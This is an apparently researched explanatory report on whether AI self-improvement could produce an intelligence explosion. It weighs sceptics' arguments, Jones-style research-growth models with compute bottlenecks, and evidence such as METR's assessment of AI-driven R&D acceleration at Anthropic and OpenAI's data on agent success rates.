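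That last argument was strong in 2016 but is weaker now, because language models can write training code and run experiments. Unlike a speech recogniser's skill, these abilities bear on the system's own design. Walsh's question about the size of the gains remains, and more recent sceptics have applied it to current models.

### Naam's five types of self-improvement

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, distinguished five types of AI self-improvement in a September 2026 guest post for the economist Noah Smith's newsletter. In Type 1, AI makes human researchers more productive. Types 2 to 4 involve more and more autonomy, but returns still diminish. Type 5 is a runaway to superintelligence, which would require increasing returns.

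Naam thinks there has been real progress on Types 1 and 2, because AI helps researchers and engineers, and powerful models can train and improve smaller ones. He had seen no clear evidence of Type 3, although the Chinese company Alibaba had just made strong claims, and certainly none of Type 4. He expects autonomous self-improvement eventually but doubts it would become Type 5 without a major conceptual breakthrough. He roughly estimates that the present feedback loop is five to ten times too weak even to sustain itself. His classification is useful because it separates autonomy from acceleration, since a company could automate all its research and still find each improvement harder to get than the last.

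Naam also accepts that AI already has narrow superintelligence, in games and increasingly in formal mathematics. Like Patel, he attributes this to checkable answers and unlimited practice. Transformer describes how an AI produces many mathematics problems, keeps the answers that pass a check, and uses them to train later models. This procedure doesn't work where no program can check the answers. Naam says this is true even in some areas of software, because it is hard to check whether a program does what people want.

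Patel would answer that the results of AI research are easy enough to check. Naam's best evidence against this is that OpenAI's models still needed human help on fairly short research tasks. A model that can measure an experiment's result may still be unable to choose which experiments are worth the compute.

Using more agents might make up for their weaker judgement. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam points out that we can't tell from this figure how much each additional agent contributed. If results grew as the number of agents to the power 0.2, doubling the results would take 2⁵ = 32 times as many agents. He thinks the available experiments on hard problems show even weaker returns, but admits that the data are limited.

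Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, expects AI to become central to its own development while progress stays closer to a straight line than an exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. AI might set the tasks instead, but he expects copies of similar models to produce similar ideas. He also argues that agents are good at improving one score, while the best researchers make many improvements work together in one model.

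### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are less concerned with how fast models improve. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, transformative technologies that people shaped and controlled. They reject a "fast takeoff" and call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of products that use them and from the adoption of those products, which they expect to take decades.

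In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish an AI's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what it can bring about in the world. They argue that many of the limits on its power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. An AI that was brilliant at designing drugs, for example, would still have to wait for clinical trials.

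In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan uses an example from his own field, software. He divides the work roughly into thirds: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. If AI cut the writing time to zero and the other two parts took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan says those two parts have, if anything, grown to fill the time saved. The interviewer, Yascha Mounk, asked what would stop AI from taking them over within ten years, especially in companies designed around AI. His question is the right one because the 1.5 limit disappears once AI can do those parts too.

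Slow adoption is also a weaker barrier to self-improvement than to economic change. The company that builds a better AI researcher is its first user, and can put it to work without waiting for customers or new laws. Experiments still take compute and time, but slow adoption by hospitals and law firms does not delay the next model.

In a July 2026 keynote in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He was "not particularly losing sleep over it", because he believed that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In a note that September, he argued that AI could take over every task people can specify, but that the ill-defined work left to people between those tasks would still limit the pace. He regards this human bottleneck as a good thing. He thinks human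 control could fail in a closed process without people in it, and he proposes regulating such processes directly.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, drew a related distinction between weak and strong recursion in Hyperdimensional in November 2026. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make better iron or railways carried the rails for new lines. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself, and Ball knows of no historical example.

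He accepts METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but suspects that the tasks were specified mostly by human researchers working towards goals set by human managers. He therefore sees plenty of evidence for weak recursion but almost none for strong recursion.

The distinction is clear but mainly about control. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from research done almost entirely by people to research done mostly by AI. This broader usage suits the question of speed better, because progress could accelerate with humans in charge or slow down without them. Ball himself says that weak recursion might bring faster progress over the next year or so than anyone has seen.

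### Growing effort and past bottlenecks

Defenders of an intelligence explosion can accept that ideas get harder to find, because progress still accelerates if research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose returns diminish so that each doubling of AI's ability takes 50% more research than the last, but each doubling also doubles the research that AI does in a month. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before (1.5 ÷ 2). If the first takes 12 months, the next two take 9 and 6¾, and the entire infinite series fits into four years. If returns diminish faster, so that each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows.

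Moore's law is as consistent with this reply as with Thorstad's argument. Chips kept improving exponentially through the eighteenfold fall in productivity because companies kept increasing their effort. Thorstad considers such increases unsustainable, and he is surely right about human researchers. But AI researchers can multiply as fast as there is compute to run them, so compute becomes the limit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence mixed but finds it plausible that returns to software research are high enough for hyperbolic growth.

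Another reply is that AI has overcome earlier bottlenecks. When gains from larger models alone began to look limited, developers found that models could do much better on mathematics and programming by reasoning longer before answering.

A history of overcoming each obstacle in turn is a good reason to expect further progress, but a weaker reason to expect a runaway. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) compares the growth of bottlenecks, B, with the growth of innovations, I. Progress stagnates if B exceeds I, stays steady if they are equal, and runs away only if I exceeds B. We would expect the same history of overcoming obstacles if progress were steady.

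### Superintelligence without an explosion

Noah Smith, who published Naam's posts, is agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion will happen and doubts that the answer matters as much as people suppose. He notes in Noahpinion that nobody calls AI's leap in mathematics since 2023 an intelligence explosion. If progress merely continues at that rate, he expects AI to be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, and eventually in physical work too. He wrote in his preface to Naam's first post that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" with or without a runaway.

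Thorstad offered a doubling every two years as an example of growth too slow for an explosion, but it would still multiply intelligence a thousandfold in 20 years, if intelligence is the sort of thing that can double. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) treats recursive improvement as only one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are further scaling, new kinds of AI, and large groups of AI agents that are more capable together than any one of them.

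Smith's forecast depends on the present pace continuing, though, and Naam argues that developers need ever more compute, money and help from AI just to maintain it. If those inputs stop growing before AI becomes good at work that no program can check, AI could outperform every mathematician and still need people to decide what it should do next.

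## Whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down

People who expect runaway self-improvement and people who expect diminishing returns mostly use the same small model, which economists developed to describe how research produces new ideas in any industry. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of AI on the version that Charles Jones published in 1995. The model reduces the disagreement to a few numbers but can't settle it. Researchers have tried to estimate most of these numbers.

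### A model of software that improves itself

Let *A* stand for software efficiency. If a developer finds a way to train an equally capable model with half the compute, *A* has doubled. Let *R* be the research effort that goes into finding such improvements. In the model,

growth rate of *A* = k × R^λ × A^(−β).

The constant k sets the pace. The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, they are only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, the growth rate of *A* that a team of fixed size can produce halves every time *A* doubles.

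Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. (This assumes that savings in training a model come with equal savings in running it.) With *A* in place of *R*, the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = k × A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as *A* rises, and each doubling takes less time. If the two are equal, the doubling time stays the same and growth is exponential. If β is larger, the software keeps improving for ever, but each doubling takes longer.

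Researchers usually express the comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes the test as whether algorithms would at least double in quality if research effort on them doubled and the number of chips stayed constant.

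Thorstad's evidence that good ideas get harder to find supports a β above zero, but a runaway is still possible as long as β stays below λ.

For example, if k = 1 and *A* starts at 1, with time t measured in years, then *A* = (1 − st)^(−1/s), where s = λ − β. When s is zero, *A* = eᵗ.

| Years | λ − β = 0.25 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
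| 3 | 256 | 20 | 9.4 |
| 4 | infinite | 55 | 16 |

A small difference in the exponents determines whether software becomes 9 or 256 times as efficient in three years. After one year, though, the three curves are still close together. Nobody measures software efficiency precisely enough to distinguish a 2.7-fold gain from a 3.2-fold one, so a runaway could be well under way before the data showed it.

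No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must stop applying some time before year four. Training an AI model takes some computation, which puts a ceiling on *A*, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many researchers. In the equation, every improvement also feeds back immediately, without waiting for a training run. Ord calls the time each cycle of improvement takes the generation time, and shows that growth can approach infinity at a definite date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. He also points out that economists' models tend to neglect growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. For example, if the growth rate doubled every year, *A* would eventually outgrow any exponential curve but still be finite at every date.

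The exponents may also change over time. Developers might start with r above 1, go through several doublings, each faster than the last, and then run out of easy ideas. The acceleration would then end, and the amount of progress made by that point might matter more to the people living through it than whether growth had once been hyperbolic.

### Estimates of r

If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is easy to calculate. A steady growth rate means that R^λ × A^(−β) stays constant, so λ times the growth rate of *R* must equal β times the growth rate of *A*. Therefore

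r = growth rate of *A* ÷ growth rate of *R*.

Cunningham and colleagues use a well-known estimate that software efficiency tripled each year up to 2024. They assume that research effort also tripled each year, because staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew twofold to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. This gives r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1, which is the border between speeding up and slowing down.

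The result is imprecise. Cunningham and colleagues collect other estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency, which range from 1.5 times for small models to 10 times for all the methods developers use. If research effort still triples each year, the low figure gives an r of about 0.4 and the high one about 2.1. The growth in research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has therefore been growing more than threefold a year, without a faster gain in efficiency, r is lower than estimated.

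Other writers think self-improvement is somewhat more likely to speed up. 80,000 Hours says that r could be below 1 but has a good chance of being higher. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas disagree. They find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They fitted a model of self-improvement to data and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. But both sides should expect the spending needed per unit of progress to rise, and this would be strong evidence against an explosion only if it rose faster than the supply of AI labour.

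Some of the disagreement is about λ alone. According to Naam, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) assumes that doubling effective research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast at a given level of efficiency. This implies that λ is about 1.4, so progress could speed up even if ideas got harder to find quite quickly. If λ were only 0.2, the sort of exponent Naam considers for large groups of agents, progress would speed up only if β were below 0.2. Each doubling of efficiency could then cut a given team's rate of progress by no more than 13%, which seems a hard condition for any field of research to meet.

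A λ above 1 means that each researcher becomes more productive as more are added, which most models of research rule out by assumption. People can get in one another's way, and agents copied from the same model may have the same ideas. But copies share what they know more easily than people do, so experience with human teams is an imperfect guide.

### When researchers run out of computers

All the estimates so far come from years in which companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time. In the simple model, AI researchers multiply while the chips stay fixed. But researchers need experiments, and experiments use compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined what happens then, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They split research effort into cognitive labour *L*, whether human or AI, and research compute *K*:

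R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here γ is the weight of compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ%. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1. Researchers might then make up for running fewer experiments by thinking harder. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and more of one is of little use without more of the other.

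Suppose γ = ½ and K = 1, and let σ be ½. The formula simplifies to

R = 2 ÷ (1 + 1/L).

One unit of labour gives R = 1, ten units give 1.8 and a thousand give 1.998. Even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could at most double research output. With σ = 2, a thousand units of labour would give R = 266, and output would have no upper limit.

If σ is below 1, *R* eventually stops growing, and only the term A^(−β) can still change the growth rate of *A*. That rate falls as long as ideas get harder to find. An explosion would require ideas to get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set one off without AI. If σ is exactly 1, an explosion requires r to exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 when compute has a weight of a half. The simple test of whether r exceeds 1 applies only if σ is above 1.

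How far the elasticity falls below 1 also matters. At σ = 0.9 and the same equal weights, research output cannot exceed 512 times its starting level, and a million times as much labour would raise it to nearly 90 times that level. Such a bottleneck would rule out an infinite explosion but would still allow a very large burst.

### Four laboratories, two answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024. They compared how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. In this version, they estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are good substitutes and a runaway is possible.

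They then allowed for the growth in the size of the leading models, since learning about a large model may require a large experiment. In this second version, the input is the number of experiments near the scale of the leading models that a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute used to train such a model. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce nothing.

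A made-up company shows how the same behaviour can support both answers. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of compute halves, and the company triples its compute per researcher. Then σ is about 1.6 (2^1.6 ≈ 3). But if the leading models also become four times as large, a near-full-size experiment costs twice as much as before, and the company runs only three quarters as many per researcher. Measured in these experiments, σ is about 0.4 (2^0.4 ≈ 4/3). Both calculations are correct, but they make different assumptions about whether researchers need raw compute or near-full-size experiments.

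The data cannot show which version is right, and they have a weakness that affects the second version more. Whitfill and Wu had almost no figures for research compute, so they relied on one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-full-size experiments therefore stays constant by assumption. Since training runs grew far faster than staff numbers, this alone pushes the estimate of σ towards zero. The ratio may also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, though the two figures may rest on different definitions of research and training.

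Whitfill and Wu advise caution about both results. Another reason for caution is that the headcounts include sales and office staff. The estimates are most useful for showing how much depends on experiments that nobody outside the companies can see.

AI researchers might get around the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the resources that one full-size test would need. A fixed advantage of this kind would not affect whether growth runs away, but one that grew as AI improved would weaken the bottleneck year after year.

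There is some evidence that small tests miss important things. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that improvements in training methods had helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version of this, in which a better algorithm brings no benefit until there is enough compute to use it, so progress on fixed hardware would stop. They also say this version may be wrong, because companies have been buying more chips every year and have therefore looked for methods that suit large training runs. An AI limited to fixed hardware could look for methods that suit small ones.

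The hardware wouldn't stay fixed for long in any case. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI fully automates software research and also automates 5% of the work in other sectors. A singularity follows within six years, partly because a richer economy funds more research. This feedback loop is slower than one involving software alone because it requires building factories.

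### The strength of the loop in 2026

AI does not yet do all the research, so today's loop is weaker than the one in the simple model. Cunningham and colleagues set out to find how much weaker. Their condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up with no growth in human labour or compute, multiplies three quantities:

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1.

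They set r at 1, as above, and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale on which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks. Past models gained about 4.5 points for every doubling of compute, and the paper assumes that a doubling of software efficiency adds the same. With r at 1, a doubling of efficiency has to double research effort, so each one-point improvement in a company's AI must increase the amount of research the company gets done by roughly 15%.

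Cunningham and colleagues had only a rough calculation of the actual figure. When Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that it made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.8. That works out to about 9% per point, compounded, so the loop had about 60% of the strength it needed.

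They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Research also needs compute, so speeding up engineers doesn't increase research effort by the same amount. For both reasons, the loop was probably weaker than 60%.

However, the average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the gain per point would have risen from 6% to 19%, and the loop would already have crossed the threshold. Nobody knows whether something like this happened, but Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate also suggests a rise.

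A doubling in the rate of progress doesn't by itself indicate a runaway. In the model, a loop at half the critical strength turns every 1% gain from people and chips into a 2% gain (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), so progress in the long run is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help. That pace lasts only while the companies keep hiring people and buying chips at the old rate.

Naam's estimate is much lower, at 10 to 20% of the strength the loop would need to sustain itself. He doubts that more AI activity means more research, partly because OpenAI was using 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per researcher but running only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the number of experiments measured research output, output would be growing as the number of tokens to the power 0.1. It is a poor measure, since the extra tokens may have gone into choosing better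 experiments, but those experiments would have to be much better to make up the difference.

Much of the gap between 60% and Naam's range could depend on how far one trusts engineers' estimates of their own productivity, which people have misjudged before. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop at 10 to 20% of the critical strength means that AI made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four times. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

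Even a loop above the threshold might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of the training process than others. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks would then apply within a single training run. If half the compute goes to a step that AI cannot improve, improving the other steps can at most double the run's efficiency. Some steps are also close to a natural limit. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

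Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty make a related argument in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026). Agents do well where they can test many ideas cheaply, such as finding better ways to prompt a model. They do less well at improving the first stage of training, where testing whether a change works at full scale takes a long and expensive run. The likely result is a growth spurt, in which agents find the easy improvements very fast and then slow down unless they have also become better at finding the harder ones.

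### The number nobody has

Two of the three quantities in the condition have at least some data behind them, but Cunningham and colleagues write that they have almost no evidence on the third, how research effort responds to AI capability. This is also the quantity most likely to change quickly. The compute bottleneck acts through it, because if compute and researchers are complements, each improvement in AI will add less research than the last. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill again call the link from capabilities to algorithmic progress the most uncertain in the model. They say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration", even though Whitfill also co-wrote the paper on compute bottlenecks.

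AI companies could supply much of the missing evidence without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their internal software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The spending split would help show how much each input contributes, because a company that minimises costs spends on each in proportion to its contribution. No company has published how much of its research budget goes on running AI systems that do research.

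Published accounts would still leave the cause of any speedup in doubt, so in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill called for experiments. A company could randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to similar research teams and compare how much each team improved the software. This would measure σ directly, but it would be expensive. Using AI agents as the labour would cost less. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both, but this would give much weaker evidence.

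The most useful experiment would give some teams a company's newest model and others an older one five ECI points behind, with the same compute and the same number of people. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop can sustain itself only if the teams with the newer model get roughly twice as much research done. To find out, a company would have to keep some of its researchers on an outdated model for months, which would probably be a bigger deterrent than the cost of the chips when it is racing competitors.

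## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

Without such an experiment, the evidence comes from company records, staff surveys, benchmarks and a few tests in which agents did research alone. These sources measure how much faster research goes when people direct it and AI does a growing share of the work. They also measure how close AI has come to a closed loop, in which it would choose the questions, run the experiments and train its successor without people. By late 2026 there was good evidence of faster research under human direction, but nobody had observed a closed loop.

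### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most detailed study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, and spending on AI agents, and they held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff. The Indian Express reports that three of the unreleased models had finished training since July.

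METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks progress on benchmarks. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking other evidence into account, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but said it would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

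The result depends on the unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because METR added newer models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. A single jump can come from one unusually good model, but a lasting increase in pace must have a continuing cause.

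METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If that means 80% of the increase over the old rate, AI accounted for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have been improving at roughly 1.2 times its old pace. METR called the 80% figure very uncertain and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. The figure is also the hardest of METR's numbers for outsiders to check, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative.

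METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would become a major bottleneck over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more data arrived. If extra researchers were useless without extra near-full-size experiments, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies, AI assistance could hardly have produced most of a doubling. Either the bottleneck is milder than that estimate implies, or METR attributes too much of the doubling to AI.

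### Compute, and other explanations

The obvious rival explanation for the acceleration is more spending on training compute. METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, which would rule out faster compute growth as the cause. But Anthropic's training runs were growing both before and after October 2025, so compute may still explain a good part of the rate in both periods.

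Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, against threefold at OpenAI, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Besides training, some of that money pays for experiments and for running the agents that help with research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) puts the median researcher's agent usage at $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. For researchers at the 90th percentile it was $23,000 a day, or nearly $6 million a year.

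The claims that AI caused the speedup and that spending caused it partly overlap, because companies get AI labour by paying for compute. Critics who credit the spending are right to the extent that the pace could fall if spending stopped growing. But the same money would have bought much less research two years earlier, when agents could do little of the work.

The baseline is also in doubt. METR says that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also says its estimate could be too low, because it had indications that some growth rates had recently risen further and because the index had sometimes understated the models' effect in the real world.

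Public data show much steadier progress. In a trend fitted before the November releases, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The comparison is loose, since the periods and the versions of the index differ. But if heavy use of agents doubled the pace of progress at every company that tried it, the difference at OpenAI should be larger, since its researchers also use agents all day. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may be the company catching up with its competitors.

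### Testing for acceleration in public data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used statistics to look for acceleration in four measures of capability: Epoch's own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. To avoid favoring curves that only fit past data well, it fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked its predictions for the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

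Three of the four measures had accelerated. A pair of straight lines fit them best overall, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The hyperbola fit less well overall, but several curves that bend upwards fit individual measures nearly as well as the lines, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, developers have not concentrated on that kind of task, and its data from before reasoning models cover only about a year.

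An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, but Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code until February 2025. The pace of progress therefore nearly doubled while people were still doing almost all the research, because they had found a better method. A second doubling would look much the same on a graph whether AI had caused it or people had found another such method, so speed alone can't show that a feedback loop is at work. This is why METR's access to internal records matters, even though the public cannot see most of them.

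Benchmarks are also weak evidence of whether the work is producing anything new. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, listed among METR's *Notes* for August 2026, therefore examines public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. The study predates the long run of mathematical results that began in September. The data on algorithms matter most for self-improvement, because a better algorithm might make the next model cheaper to train, while a new theorem or a newly found security flaw usually would not.

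### How much faster researchers work

Most of the dramatic figures are about individual staff. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their value.

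Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what an eightfold rise in code might mean for a researcher's whole output. In the July 2026 note, METR (2026) uses the formula

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

Here U is how many times more productive the researcher becomes, β is the share of time that coding took before AI, g is how many times faster coding has become, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work. Nobody observes g directly, but it can be calculated from the increase in code if researchers divide their time sensibly. Suppose coding used to take a third of their time, σ is 2, and they now produce eight times as much code. They would then be spending two thirds of their time on coding and doing it four times as fast. Their total output would only double, because U = 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. For the same increase in code, U would be about 1.7 if coding had taken a quarter of the time,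 and about 2.9 if it had taken half.

Kwa concluded that the gain was plausibly more than twofold. The calculation treats the extra code as equal in value to the old, which Anthropic's caveat gives reason to doubt. It is most useful for showing how a very large change in one part of the work can produce only a moderate change in the whole.

Staff estimates are much higher. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. By October, users of the best internal model reported a factor of about 12 in informal Slack polls. METR treated those polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by as much. METR had already asked Anthropic in May, when reviewing an earlier risk report by the company, to survey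 more people and change how it framed the questions.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one straightforward reading of such an answer: Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI assistance or to lose all of it and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. An engineer who finishes four times as many small programs may still think about the results no faster than before.

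People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI use randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Afterwards they thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The tools were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is of historical interest, but the gap between the programmers' estimates and the measured result still matters.

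Anthropic's official estimate was lower than its staff's. In its August risk report, the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which also read the private version, concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. A doubling is thus near the middle of the serious estimates, and a factor of 12 is far outside them.

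### Tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI has published the best data on what agents do without help. It had an AI classifier judge a sample of researchers' real sessions with coding agents. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the models improved, which could have raised or lowered the rates.

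Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. An apparently finished task could also contain mistakes that took a person a lot of work to correct.

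These figures look low compared with METR's time horizons. On METR's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 completed half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what the benchmark can measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives the doubling time for these horizons since 2023 as about 129 days, and notes that the newest models have no published horizon.

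Part of the difference lies in the success rate one asks for. METR assumes that the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer, roughly as

odds = (h/t)^b,

where t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b says how steeply success falls off. A curve of this kind through OpenAI's two October figures, taking the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives a b of about 0.66. The agents would then succeed half the time on tasks of a little over two hours, and 80% of the time on tasks of only about a quarter of an hour. Two points are a thin basis for a curve, but METR's own results show a similar drop. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports 4 hours 49 minutes at the 50% level and 27 minutes at 80%.

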